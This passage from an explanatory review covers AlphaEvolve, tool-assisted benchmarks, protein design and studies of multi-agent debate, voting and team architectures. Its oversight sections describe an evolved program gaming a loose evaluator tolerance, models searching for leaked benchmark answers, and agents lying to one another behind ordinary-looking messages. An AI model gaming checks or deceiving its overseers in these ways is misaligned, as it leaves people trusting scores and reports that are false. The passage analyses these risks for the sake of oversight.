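The language models improved a program that searches for these weights, rather than writing the weights themselves. The initial program used gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the error. Novikov and colleagues document one case in which 15 successive changes produced a much better search. Some changes added random noise to help the program escape from dead ends, and another penalised weights that were far from whole or half numbers.

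The evaluator ran each version from many random starting points and recorded the lowest r it reached and how often it did so. It also rounded the weights to the nearest whole or half number, so a solution had to be exact. The models proposed search methods, and ordinary numerical software ran the searches and checked the results.

According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), the researchers tested AlphaEvolve on 54 combinations of matrix sizes. It equalled the best known result on 38, improved on it in 14, and fell short on two. DeepMind's earlier AlphaTensor, which was specialised for matrix multiplication, had improved on Strassen's algorithm for 4×4 matrices only in arithmetic modulo 2, where it needed 47 multiplications.

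Davis doubted that the 48-multiplication method was useful because it relies on complex numbers. Multiplying two complex numbers takes three real multiplications, so using the method on real matrices might take between 50 and 144 real multiplications. In the same month, Dumas and Pernet (2025) resolved this objection in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* by converting AlphaEvolve's solution into one that needs only rational numbers. *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices* (2026) then improved the method's accuracy.

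These later versions still use 48 multiplications. A catalogue at the Université de Lille that includes work from 2026 lists no lower number, and Epoch AI poses reaching 47 as a challenge. Davis also points out that theorists have methods whose number of operations grows only as n to the power 2.37, but these are completely impractical.

### Fifty open problems and some practical ones

Novikov and colleagues also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in analysis, combinatorics, number theory and geometry, starting from simple or random constructions. It matched the best known result on about 75 percent of them and beat it on about 20 percent. Some of the results it matched may already be optimal.

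Many of the gains were small. The kissing problem asks how many spheres can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. AlphaEvolve raised the record in 11 dimensions from 592 to 593, while the best proven upper limit is 868. On a problem about overlapping sets posed by Paul Erdős, the improvement was in the sixth decimal place. Davis wondered how much mathematicians would care, and thought the methods in the two earlier papers that reached 592 made them more interesting mathematically. But Mario Krenn, who leads a laboratory on AI in science, called the work "quite spectacular" in Scientific American's *New Google AI Chatbot Tackles Complex Math and Science*.

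Davis also asked how much human time the results had taken and how many attempts had failed, neither of which DeepMind had published. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) says that the team set up most of the mathematical experiments within hours. But *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), which studied how experts use the system, found that the experts spent many months discovering the hidden constraints and rewards that led it to valid solutions. Both can be true because writing a first evaluator may take an afternoon, but a poor result often reveals that the evaluator left something out, and the expert then has to work out what they wanted.

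AlphaEvolve has also improved Google's own systems. It sped up an important program used to train the Gemini models by 23 percent on average, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1 percent. Since AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini, this is a small case of AI helping to improve itself. Novikov and colleagues describe such gains as moderate and say that each round of improvement takes months.

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reported several uses of the system in sciences other than mathematics. Researchers used it to improve a program that corrects DNA sequencing errors, which then made 30 percent fewer mistakes in detecting genetic variants. They also used it to raise the share of electricity-grid problems for which a neural network found a workable solution, from 14 percent to over 88 percent. The range of uses is wider than Davis expected in 2025, having seen no evidence then that the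 system would be useful in sciences other than mathematics. In each of these cases, however, the researchers already had something they could measure.

### Tools and stronger models in late 2026

Giving one model the same test with and without tools is a simple way to measure what the tools add. Humanity's Last Exam consists of 2,500 very difficult questions from many academic fields. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview scored 56.8 percent without tools and 64.7 percent with them, according to an extract titled *Humanity's Last Exam* from the model's documentation. The tools, which included web search and running code, reduced the number of wrong answers by nearly a fifth.

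Some of this gain may come from extra computation. With tools, the model could use up to 3 million tokens on a question, with the harness condensing its context every 50,000 tokens. Without a tool-free run of the same length, the tools' own contribution is unknown.

A newer model can also score higher without tools. Labellerr's *Claude Fable 5 vs Mythos 5* reports that Claude Fable 5 reached 59.0 percent without them. That is 2.2 points above Mythos Preview's tool-free score, whereas tools had added 7.9 points. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announces further improvements in coding, reasoning and vision. Comparing a new model with tools to an older one without them would therefore mix the effect of the tools with that of the newer model, making the tools look more useful than they are.

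Protein design allows a different comparison, between a general model and specialised ones. On November 24, 2026, OpenAI announced in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* that its general-purpose models could design proteins by reasoning and writing code. For one target, a receptor in the immune system, the model proposed how a designed protein might fit it, then wrote and ran programs to explore shapes and building blocks that would support the fit.

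In the main laboratory test, GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small proteins meant to attach to five targets, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026). Specialised models still worked out the sequences of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, and chose which candidates to test. Of the 322 proteins tested, 35 (10.9 percent) attached to their targets, with at least one success for every target. The original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design model, reported a 19 percent success rate.

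The two percentages come from separate experiments, so they are only a rough guide to which approach is better. The test also couldn't measure how much the specialised models helped, because it included no designs made without them. A second experiment, which rewrote existing proteins, succeeded much more often. Of 182 redesigned sequences for the binding parts of small antibodies, 128 (70 percent) attached to their targets.

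General models may also need less specialised help over time. On MotifBench, a test in which a computer judges the designs, GPT-6.2 did slightly worse than RFdiffusion, but a newer internal model at OpenAI did better, with 43.7 percent of its designs meeting the criteria compared with 27.8 percent of RFdiffusion's. If laboratory tests confirm this, the general model will be the best single part of such a system, and researchers will have to show that the specialised models still improve the results.

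### Where there is no score

AlphaEvolve's main limitation, as Novikov and colleagues acknowledge, is that it needs a program that can score answers. In the protein work, for example, only a laboratory test can show whether a new protein attaches to its target, and a loop that needs thousands of evaluations would be very slow if each one involved growing and testing a protein. A simulation would be faster, but the search would then favour proteins that work in the simulation, even if they fail in the laboratory.

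The score also has to reflect partial progress. In the matrix search, the evaluator counted how many random starts reached the lowest number of multiplications, so a slightly better program could score higher before it set a record. An evaluator that returned only "solved" or "not solved" would give the search no direction until it had already succeeded. This is a problem even for very reliable evaluators, such as the Lean proof checker.

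AlphaEvolve can use a language model to score qualities that are hard to define in code, such as a program's simplicity, though Novikov and colleagues had not optimised the system for this use. The model that scores a program and the model that wrote it may make correlated errors.

Davis therefore disagrees that AlphaEvolve is general-purpose. Its models have very broad knowledge, but the system can work only on tasks where someone has found a way to measure success. Many mental tasks, such as advising a friend or deciding which scientific question is worth asking, have no such measure. In AlphaEvolve, a person makes the most important judgement, about what counts as a good answer, before the loop begins.

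### What the record shows

AlphaEvolve is easier to oversee than most systems built from language models. Its database stores the programs it has tried, with their scores and outputs, so an overseer can trace a result back through the changes that led to it. The models can edit only the marked parts of the code and cannot change the evaluator. Davis calls the system "no more an agent than a desk calculator or the C compiler". Eric Drexler's proposal, Comprehensive AI Services, would extend this kind of narrow, task-bound design to AI as a whole.

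The final product is also something people can read. One of AlphaEvolve's programs helps decide which machine in Google's data centres should run a new job. Let c be the fraction of a machine's free processing power that the job would use, and m the fraction of its free memory. The program gives the machine the score

−(c + m + m/c + c/m)

and prefers the machine with the highest score. The last two terms penalise imbalance. If a job would use half of each resource, the score is −3. If it would use 90 percent of the processing power and 10 percent of the memory, the score is about −10.1, because the machine would be left with plenty of memory that no other job could use. This rule recovers on average 0.7 percent of Google's computing resources worldwide. Google chose it over a neural network partly because engineers could understand and debug it.

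The record is much less helpful if the evaluator measures the wrong thing. *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026), an account of using AlphaEvolve in algebraic geometry, points out that the system improves whatever the evaluator measures. Suppose a user wants to pack circles into a square, and the evaluator ignores overlaps smaller than a millionth of a unit to allow for rounding errors. A program could then gain a little by making every circle overlap its neighbours very slightly. An overseer who looked only at the scores would see steady progress, even though a new best result in the sixth decimal place might be due entirely to the overlaps.

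Tests of language models have the same weakness. A model that takes Humanity's Last Exam with web search could find the answers online, and its score would then partly measure how well it searches for leaked answers. Anthropic blocked websites known to discuss the questions and had another model, Claude Opus 4.6, read all the transcripts for signs that answers had been found this way. Confirmed cases were marked wrong.

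Google used several safeguards for programs it meant to rely on. It tested the data-centre rule on recent workloads that the search had not used, and it used the rule only to rank machines that other software had already found suitable. When AlphaEvolve rewrote part of the code that runs a large language model, the evaluator compared the old and new versions on random inputs. A rare input could still have produced a wrong answer, so human experts confirmed that the final version was correct for every possible input. They could do this because they had to check only the finished program, not the thousands that the search had produced.

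## Mindstorms and debate: language models that question and vote with one another

AlphaEvolve needs a program that can score its answers. Where no such program exists, language models might still be able to check each other's work. In 2023, two groups of researchers tried having models question and correct one another, and both borrowed Minsky's phrase "society of mind" to describe their systems.

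### Mindstorms

In *Mindstorms in Natural Language-Based Societies of Mind*, Zhuge, Liu and colleagues (2023) connected neural networks that exchange messages in plain English, and called several rounds of this exchange a "mindstorm". Jürgen Schmidhuber, a member of the group, had proposed in 2015 that one network could learn to query another by sending it strings of numbers and interpreting the reply. Using English instead of numbers allows a new model to be added without changing how the others communicate, and lets people read or join the conversation.

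The task with the clearest measurements was answering multiple-choice questions about photographs. The society had five members. Two were copies of text-davinci-003, an OpenAI language model that could not see images. The other three were small vision models, which could describe a picture but were poor at reasoning. They worked as follows:

1. Each vision model describes the photograph.
2. One language model, the organizer, reads the question and the descriptions and asks a narrower question.
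3. The vision models answer, and the organizer uses their answers to ask another question. This continues for ten rounds.
4. The organizer summarises the conversation.
5. The other language model, the leader, reads the summary and chooses an answer.

In one example, the task was to identify the century in which the objects in a photograph of an airliner were invented. The organizer asked about the style of the plane and then about the year of the first powered flight. One vision model answered 1903, and another answered "By the first mate". The organizer's summary included the date but not the nonsensical answer, and the leader chose the twentieth century.

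The society answered 67.4 percent of about 1,100 questions correctly. The language model alone, given a written caption of each image, scored 54.5 percent, and the best earlier model trained specially for the task scored 60.3 percent. The society's score depended heavily on how many questions the organizer asked, and also on the number of vision models. It was only 55.8 percent after a single round, barely more than the language model with a caption, and 59.5 percent after ten rounds with only one vision model.

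The language model lacked information about the image and got it from the conversation. The vision models therefore acted much like tools, and the result is weak evidence that models with the same abilities gain from talking to each other. Models that can both process images and reason have since become common, so a fair comparison today would be with one such model given the image directly.

Conversation could also add mistakes. When the society captioned news photographs, its captions matched the accompanying articles better than those of a single vision model, with an average similarity score of 20.6 compared with 11.3. But for a photograph from an article about ash from an Icelandic volcano, the vision model wrote "a volcano is a volcano that is a volcano", and the society expanded this into a vivid paragraph about an eruption in Hawaii.

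The largest society used 129 copies of ChatGPT to improve instructions for an image generator. Each of 26 "artists" consisted of three copies that developed a proposal in one style, such as Cubism. Fifty "critics" with assigned professions, including a dentist and a truck driver, voted on the proposals, and a collector counted the votes. Zhuge and colleagues judged the resulting images more artistic, but they did so by eye from a few examples and didn't test whether fifty critics chose better than one.

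### Monarchy and democracy

In the photograph task, the leader decided alone, which Zhuge and colleagues call a monarchy. They also tried a democracy, in which they gave the vision models three rights, one after another. The scores below are for five rounds of questions.

| Rights of the vision models | Correct answers |
| --- | --- |
| None (monarchy) | 66.2% |
| See each other's answers | 64.2% |
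| Also change their own answers | 63.2% |
| Also vote on the final answer (democracy) | 63.4% |

Most of democracy's loss in performance appeared as soon as the vision models could see each other's answers, and the final vote caused none of it. These results suggest a different cause from the one Zhuge and colleagues suspected, which was that the vision models understood language too poorly to help make the final decision.

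Voting did slightly better on another task, finding a moment in a long video from a written description. Four copies of ChatGPT each read a different part of the description, discussed the question and then either voted or left the decision to an editor. The voters' first choice was right for 17 of 192 queries and the editor's for 13. A difference of four queries is too small to show which arrangement is better. A specialised system found the right moment more than twice as often as either.

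### An economy of minds

None of these societies learned from experience. Zhuge and colleagues proposed that future ones could do so through an "economy of minds", in which members pay each other for services. A member earns money when it satisfies a customer, and it pays rent and taxes. A member that runs out of money disappears, while a rich one can copy itself and give the copies part of its wealth.

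Any learning society has to work out who contributed to a success that came much later, and payments would address this difficulty. Suppose a leader pays a vision model three dollars for a useful description, then earns ten dollars for a correct answer. The vision model's income now reflects its usefulness, and it can pay whoever helped it. But a confident wrong description would earn the same three dollars if the leader could not recognise the mistake.

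The economy remained a proposal. Zhuge and colleagues imagined language models writing the contracts and judging disputes, and they warned that members' efforts to maximise their income might conflict with what people want. They recommended studying such systems in isolation first.

### Debate between copies of one model

Yilun Du and colleagues tested a simpler method, which they described as a "society of minds", in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (2023). Several copies of one model answer a question independently. Each copy then reads the others' answers and reasoning and writes a new answer. This step can be repeated for several rounds.

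With three copies of GPT-3.5 and two rounds, debate raised accuracy on every test. Accuracy on facts in biographies rose from 66.0 to 73.8 percent, and on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, from 63.9 to 71.1 percent. On two mathematical tests, Du and colleagues also measured what a majority vote achieved without any exchange of arguments:

| Test | One answer | Majority vote | Debate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
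| Arithmetic | 67.0% | 69.0% | 81.8% |
| School mathematics | 77% | 81% | 85% |

Voting alone accounts for half of the gain on school mathematics but only 2 of the nearly 15 points gained on arithmetic. The arithmetic result is the paper's best evidence that reading other answers helps. However, debate also used more computation. By the formula for equal budgets in the first section, three agents debating for two rounds use about as much computation as nine independent answers if prompts are as long as answers, so a fair comparison would be with a vote among nine answers.

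The gains levelled off after about four rounds. Some debates also ended with all the copies confidently agreeing on a wrong answer.

### The mathematics of voting

A vote can be more accurate than any of the voters. Suppose five voters answer a yes-or-no question, and each is right 70 percent of the time, independently of the others. The majority is right if at least three of them are, which has probability

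10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.84

When voters are usually right, adding more of them raises the majority's chance of being right towards certainty, as the Marquis de Condorcet showed in 1785. When voters are usually wrong, the majority is less reliable than a single voter. If each of five voters is right only 40 percent of the time, the majority is right about 32 percent of the time. On open-ended questions, the most common answer may be correct even if most voters are wrong, because wrong answers can differ from one another while right ones agree.

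Independence is the assumption most likely to fail. Suppose that half the time all five voters give one shared answer, perhaps because they all misread the question in the same way, and that this answer is also right 70 percent of the time. The group's accuracy is then

0.5 × 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.84 ≈ 0.77

Even a million such voters could not do better than 85 percent, because in half the cases they would amount to one voter.

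The copies of GPT-3.5 were clearly not independent and tended to fail on the same questions. Three independent voters who are each right 67 percent of the time would be right at least 74.5 percent of the time by majority vote, but the copies' vote on arithmetic was right only 69 percent of the time.

Statisticians measure this overlap by the correlation ρ between the voters' errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the voters always fail together. Each voter is right with probability p. The share of n voters who are right then varies from question to question with variance

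(p(1 − p) / n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

For independent voters the second factor is 1. A correlated group therefore has the same variance as a smaller independent group, whose size is

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Leslie Kish published this formula in 1965 for surveys, in which people from the same neighbourhood often give similar answers. In the example of the shared answer, ρ is 0.5, so five voters provide as much evidence as about 1.7 independent ones, and a hundred provide as much as about two. The equivalent number of independent voters can never exceed 1/ρ, however many voters join.

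Effective size alone does not determine accuracy. A hundred voters from the example would be right about 85 percent of the time, while two independent voters who broke ties by tossing a coin would be right only 70 percent. The formula is most useful for showing when more voters would add almost nothing.

### What the exchange of arguments adds

A debate that ends in a vote can improve answers through the discussion or through the vote, and researchers have tried to separate the two effects. In *Debate or Vote* (2025), Hyeong Kyu Choi and colleagues argue that the discussion alone does not make agents more accurate on average.

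Their model resembles drawing balls from an urn. Suppose an agent's belief is an urn with seven white balls, which stand for the right answer, and three black balls for a wrong one. The agent draws a ball to choose its answer, and its neighbours have urns with the same mixture. When the agent reads a neighbour's answer, it adds a ball of that colour to its own urn. The expected share of white balls afterwards is

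0.7 × 8/11 + 0.3 × 7/11 = 0.7

which is the same as before. A quantity whose expected next value equals its present value is called a martingale. Individual debates may still end well or badly, but the improvements and the losses cancel out. In this model, only the vote improves on a single agent.

Choi and colleagues also ran debates between copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. On six of seven tests, the agents' average accuracy was lower in the fifth round than in the first. On the seventh, a test of common sense, it rose by about one point. Some of the declines were tiny, but accuracy on formal logic fell from 49 to 40 percent. That drop is too large to call neutral, so debate seems to have done harm there.

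That leaves the large gain on arithmetic in 2023 to explain. One possibility is that the copies benefited from a second attempt and would have done as well without reading anyone else's work. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, tested this with a kind of placebo. In their experiment, every agent revised its answer twice, but what it read before revising differed:

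- In debate, it read the other agents' answers to the same question.
- In self-correction, it read only its own previous answer.
- In the placebo condition, it read answers to unrelated questions, of about the same length.

On 1,017 difficult word problems, a single answer from Qwen2.5-7B was right only 10 percent of the time. Voting after self-correction raised accuracy by 18.2 percentage points, and voting after debate raised it by 16.4. Debate and self-correction scored within five points of each other on all three tests. The other agents' arguments therefore contributed little or nothing on these tests, at least when every agent was a copy of the same small model. Debate also used far more compute, because each agent had to read so much text.

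### Thirty agents that count as one or two

The title of Bertalanič and Fortuna's paper refers to Maximilien Ringelmann, a French engineer who found in the early twentieth century that people pulling a rope together each pull less hard than they would alone. Something similar happens to the evidence in a group of agents. Bertalanič and Fortuna measured the correlation between agents in teams of up to 30 and described how it changes with team size N by

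ρ_N = c × N^(−β)

If β is 0, the correlation stays the same as the team grows, and the effective size cannot exceed 1/c. If β is between 0 and 1, each new agent increases the effective size, but by less than the one before. Estimates from teams of two, three and five agents predicted the results for teams of up to 30 with an average error of 5 to 12 percent.

Debate almost always put a fixed ceiling on a group's effective size, at about 1.2 members on two multiple-choice tests and about 1.8 on the word problems. Without debate, 30 agents working on the word problems reached an effective size of about six.

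Debate lowers the ceiling because agents that disagree with the majority tend to give in. Suppose a dissenting agent has a 20 percent chance of switching each time it reads a majority answer. After eight readings, about 17 percent (0.8⁸) of the disagreement remains. In Bertalanič and Fortuna's model, reading four other agents in each of two rounds has about the same effect as reading two in each of four rounds. Their measurements roughly matched the model, especially for debates longer than one round. More rounds and more connections therefore both reduce the variety that a vote depends on. Anthropic's experiments with groups of agents, described in a later section, found a related tendency for copies to behave identically.

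These effective sizes mostly measure how varied the answers are, so a small one can mean that the agents agree because they are all correct. Qwen3-8B, a model that reasons at length before answering, was right 87 percent of the time on one test, and five copies of it had an effective size of 1.02 after debate. But five agents with that accuracy and independent errors would show a correlation of at least 0.7 by the same measure. The six effective members on the word problems gave many different wrong answers, which is why their vote was hardly more accurate than a debate. When Bertalanič and Fortuna measured only whether answers were right or wrong, the word problems had a fixed ceiling in every condition.

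### The same budget for one agent and for a team

Tran and Kiela also tested their theoretical argument for single agents, described in the first section. They gave a single agent and five kinds of team the same maximum number of thinking tokens to answer questions that require linking several facts, such as where the director of a certain film was born. In their version of debate, two agents answer and criticise each other, and another model call produces the final answer. In their ensemble, a judge chooses among independent answers. In the sequential team, a planner divides the question into steps for different agents.

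The table shows the average accuracy over four models and two sets of questions.

| Thinking tokens | Single agent | Debate | Ensemble | Sequential team |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 29.0% | 37.0% | 28.0% | 36.4% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 38.8% | 33.3% | 37.9% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 42.0% | 42.0% | 38.7% |

One hundred tokens were too few for any system to reason usefully. From 500 tokens up, the single agent had the highest average or was within a fraction of a point of it. Debate was the most reliable of the teams. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest model tested, debate did slightly better than the single agent on the harder questions.

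The budget favored the teams because it excluded the tokens that agents used to read each other's messages. The Gemini models also tended to stop thinking well before the limit when called only once, so a team, which calls the model several times, could use more of its budget. With these models, the single agent did better when it was instructed to think through ambiguities before answering.

Tran and Kiela then compared the single agent with the sequential team question by question. With Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1,000 tokens, only the single agent was right on 124 of 1,175 questions, and only the team on 72. The team considered about twice as many people, places and things, which sometimes uncovered an answer the single agent had missed but often led away from the question. In 23 cases the team found the right answer in its reasoning but left it out of its final answer. A perfect method of choosing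 between the two systems' answers would have scored 39 percent, compared with 33 for the single agent and 29 for the team, so using both would help only with a reliable way to choose.

The sequential team did beat the single agent when Tran and Kiela damaged the text heavily. The single agent was still ahead with 30 percent of the tokens in the context replaced by random ones, but the team was clearly better with 70 percent replaced. Adding irrelevant sentences did not put the team ahead. All of these results concern written questions answered without tools. The 260-configuration experiment in the next section adds tools.

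### Mixing different models

Different models might share fewer mistakes than copies of one model. Bertalanič and Fortuna mixed agents from three families, Qwen, Llama and Ministral, in equal numbers. The ceiling on effective size rose from about 1.2 to 1.9 on one multiple-choice test, from 1.2 to 1.8 on the other and from 1.8 to 2.9 on the word problems. None of their changes to how the agents communicated raised it as consistently. Even so, 30 agents from three families provided only as much evidence as two or three independent agents.

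More variety also doesn't guarantee more accuracy, because the variety may come from weaker models. Suppose one model is right 90 percent of the time, two others are right 60 percent of the time, and their errors are independent. A majority vote is then right only about 79 percent of the time, worse than the strong model alone, because the two weaker models sometimes outvote it.

The gains from debate between different models can be very small. *HCP-MAD* (2026) presents a method in which different models debate and some agents' votes count for more than others'. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, the method scored 54.0 percent, compared with 52.5 percent for a simple majority vote of independent agents. On the test's 198-question version, that is a difference of three questions. In the 2023 work on debate, ChatGPT and Google's Bard together solved 17 of 20 math problems, but that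 sample is also too small to support a firm conclusion.

### The case for debate

Defenders of debate can reasonably object that the urn model leaves out the main reason for arguing. An agent in the model adds a ball for every answer it reads, without judging whether the reasoning is sound. People can often recognise a correct proof they could not have found, and a language model may be able to do the same. If so, one agent with a good argument could persuade four mistaken agents that would otherwise outvote it.

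*Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) supports this reply mathematically. It shows that debate improves beliefs on average if agents report their confidence and are more confident when they are right. In the urn example, if right answers are more confident and add two white balls, while wrong ones still add one black ball, the expected share of white balls rises from 70 to about 72 percent. If wrong answers are more confident and add two black balls, while right ones add one white ball, the share falls to about 68 percent.

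The value of debate then depends on whether models' confidence matches their accuracy. *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (Giovannelli and Kent, 2026) cites evidence that language models become more confident during a debate, not better calibrated.

Training could plausibly make debate useful. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) adds to the urn model a private judgement that each agent makes after reading the debate. If training makes this judgement favour correct answers, even slightly, the agents' beliefs drift towards the truth and the neutrality result no longer holds. However, a model trained to judge arguments better might also judge its own better, which would make it a stronger single agent.

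In another theory, Hu and colleagues (2025) identify conditions under which a debate outperforms a vote on its opening answers. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) treats this theory and the urn model as complementary. The two make different assumptions, so both can be correct, and experiments have to determine which assumptions fit a given group of models.

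The quality of the opening answers also limits what a debate can achieve. *When Debate Helps* (2026) found that debates gained more when the first proposals more often included a correct answer that had not yet won. This fits Tran and Kiela's finding that having both systems would help only someone who could choose between them. It also explains why diversity can matter even if the exchange is neutral, since a group of different models is more likely to propose a correct answer at the start.

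Giovannelli and Kent concede that voting explains most of the gains on questions with a known answer. They argue that debate is really for contestable questions, where any position might yield to a better argument. In their system, which they link to Minsky's idea, agents with different philosophical outlooks maintain explicit lists of claims, assumptions and evidence, each with a strength between 0 and 1. No claim may be stronger than its weakest support. The strength of an agent's overall position is

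average strength of its claims × n / (n + 1)

where n is the number of claims. Four claims that average 0.8 give a position a strength of 0.64. Adding a fifth claim with a strength of only 0.7 raises this to 0.65, so an agent can strengthen its position by adding a weaker argument. The experiments also showed that the values assigned to the adjudicator largely determine where the debate goes. The system may well clarify a disagreement, but without a known answer it is hard to tell whether the agents' views have improved.

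### Agreement as evidence

Zhuge and colleagues considered the readable messages an important advantage but also pointed out a risk. A theorem about elections implies that under almost any voting rule with three or more options, a voter can sometimes gain by misrepresenting its preferences. Agents with their own goals could therefore have a reason to lie to each other, and their messages would still look like ordinary discussion.

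Honest agents can also mislead an overseer, because debate produces agreement whether or not it improves the answers. On Bertalanič and Fortuna's word problems, agreement between agents rose from 0.51 before debate to 0.78 after it, but accuracy was no higher than with self-correction. An overseer who saw only the final round might mistake 30 matching answers for 30 independent opinions. The first-round answers, written before the agents read one another's, better indicate how much doubt there was, and keeping them requires no extra model calls.

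## One model or a team: the 260-configuration experiment

The debate experiments involved no tools, but agents now do much of their work with tools, searching the web or editing code over many steps. A team might be more useful for this work because its members can look in different places.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, December 2025) compared single agents with teams on tasks of this kind. The researchers, from Google and MIT, later enlarged the study, and *Nature Machine Intelligence* published it in 2026 as *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*.

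### Five arrangements and six kinds of task

Each configuration in the study is one model, in one arrangement, on one benchmark. There were five arrangements:

- **Single:** one agent does all the work and keeps all of it in one memory.
- **Independent:** three agents work in parallel without communicating, and a final step joins their outputs.
- **Centralised:** an orchestrator divides the task among three agents, reviews what they return and can send them back to work for up to five rounds.
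- **Decentralised:** three agents discuss the task directly for three rounds and settle on an answer.
- **Hybrid:** an orchestrator directs the agents, which can also message each other.

In the independent arrangement, the final step collects the agents' outputs without comparing or voting on them, which makes the arrangement weaker than the ensembles in the previous section. The experiment therefore does not compare teams with one natural alternative, a vote among agents that work separately.

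The nine models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and ranged from small models, such as GPT-5 nano, to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers ran all nine in five arrangements on four benchmarks, which made 180 configurations. Anthropic withdrew one of its models before they added the last two benchmarks, so each of those contributed 40 configurations from the remaining eight models. Every arrangement had the same prompts, tools and total reasoning budget, which averaged 4,800 tokens per attempt.

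### Where teams gained and lost

The table shows the single agent's average success rate and the relative change with the best and worst kind of team.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9% | Centralised, +81% | Independent, +57% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | Decentralised, +9% | Independent, −35% |
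| Workbench (office tasks) | 62.9% | Decentralised, +6% | Independent, −11% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4% | Independent, +2% | Centralised, −19% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 52.2% | Hybrid, −2% | Independent, −15% |
| PlanCraft (crafting in *Minecraft*) | 56.8% | Hybrid, −39% | Independent, −70% |

On Finance Agent, success rose from 34.9 to 63.1 percent, a relative gain of 81 percent. On PlanCraft, independent teams succeeded only 17 percent of the time. The average change across all benchmarks and kinds of team was −0.3 percent, so the task mattered far more than the decision to use a team. Results on the two software benchmarks are the least certain because each model attempted only 20 tasks on them.

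### A merger and a wall

The questions in Finance Agent might take a junior analyst 15 to 30 minutes. In one example about a merger, the single agent searched the news and then company filings, but after five more turns its research was still too narrow. The centralised team gave regulation and news to one agent, filings to a second and the effect on operations to a third, and the orchestrator combined their findings. No agent needed another's result to start. Each could also read its own sources closely and return a short summary, so little was lost in combining them.

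PlanCraft is different because each action changes what can be done next. A single agent made a diorite wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, moving six blocks of diorite into the crafting grid and crafting the wall. The centralised team had one agent research the recipe, a second check an inventory that all of them could already see and a third craft the wall. Only the third agent's work was necessary. The other two used part of a fixed token budget on messages, and three agents sharing 4,800 tokens have only 1,600 each before they start communicating.

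Handovers, which a single agent doesn't need, are riskier when the steps have to follow one another. Suppose a task has five steps, each done by a different agent, and one handover in ten loses something essential. Even if every agent does its own step perfectly, all four handovers succeed only about 66 percent of the time (0.9⁴).

SWE-bench lies between these extremes. Several agents can read different parts of a program at once, but they eventually have to produce a single consistent fix.

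### How equal were the budgets?

Kim and colleagues call the extra work that a team does its **coordination overhead**, defined as

(T_team − T_single) / T_single

where T is the number of turns, each a step of reasoning and response. A centralised team took 27.7 turns on average and a single agent 7.2, which gives an overhead of 285 percent.

| Arrangement | Success | Turns | Overhead | Trace-level error amplification |
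| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single | 46.6% | 7.2 | 0% | 1.0 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 11.4 | 58% | 17.2 |
| Decentralised | 47.7% | 26.1 | 263% | 7.8 |
| Centralised | 46.3% | 27.7 | 285% | 4.4 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 44.3 | 515% | 5.1 |

These numbers seem inconsistent with an equal-budget comparison. Kim and colleagues write that they matched both the reasoning tokens and the maximum number of steps. But according to their implementation details, a single agent can take at most 10 steps, while the three workers in a centralised team can take 45 in total (three each in each of five rounds). The single agent also had about three times as many successes per thousand tokens as the centralised team. The two succeeded about equally often, so the team must have used about three times as many tokens by that count.

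Teams could therefore probably run more searches. This makes their losses on PlanCraft more striking, but it weakens the result on Finance Agent, where the single agent hadn't searched widely enough. Some of the teams' gain there might disappear if the single agent could also take 45 steps.

Kim and colleagues also fitted a formula for how turns increase with the number of agents n:

T = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724

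The formula predicts about 157 turns for a team of ten, but that is a long extrapolation from averages for systems of at most four agents. Even at the same size, a decentralised team took more than twice as many turns as an independent one. In a smaller test with up to nine agents, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best in teams of seven, while decentralised teams of the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did best at a smaller size. Neither test provides much evidence about very large teams on long projects, such as the one in the next section.

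### Error amplification

The study has two measures of **error amplification**, and they give very different impressions. The task-level measure compares how often the two systems fail:

(1 − P_team) / (1 − P_single)

where P is the success rate. Independent teams failed on 63.0 percent of tasks and single agents on 53.4 percent, a ratio of about 1.2. Kim and colleagues put this measure at roughly 1.1 to 1.3.

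The trace-level measure in the table's last column uses agents' transcripts to estimate how much extra work coordination failures cause. It is 17.2 for independent teams and 4.4 for centralised ones. *Towards a science of scaling agent systems*, a Google Research post by Kim and Liu (2026), presents these figures under the heading "Architecture as a safety feature" and describes error amplification as the rate at which one agent's mistake reaches the final result. Independent agents fail about 1.2 times as often, but a reader of the post could easily conclude that they give 17 times as many wrong answers.

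The value of 17.2 is also puzzling because independent agents exchange no messages, and the study's own error classification lists no coordination failures among them. It is hard to see what the metric measures in their case.

The classification gives better evidence that an orchestrator's review is useful. Single agents left out facts they had already established in 15.8 to 25.2 percent of cases, compared with 8.3 percent for centralised teams. Coordination failures, such as two agents misreading each other or disagreeing about who does what, rose from 1.8 percent of cases in centralised teams to 12.4 percent in hybrid teams, where the workers also message each other. The orchestrator also gives an overseer one convenient place to check, because it sees all the results, but its mistakes affect everything.

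### The 45 percent threshold

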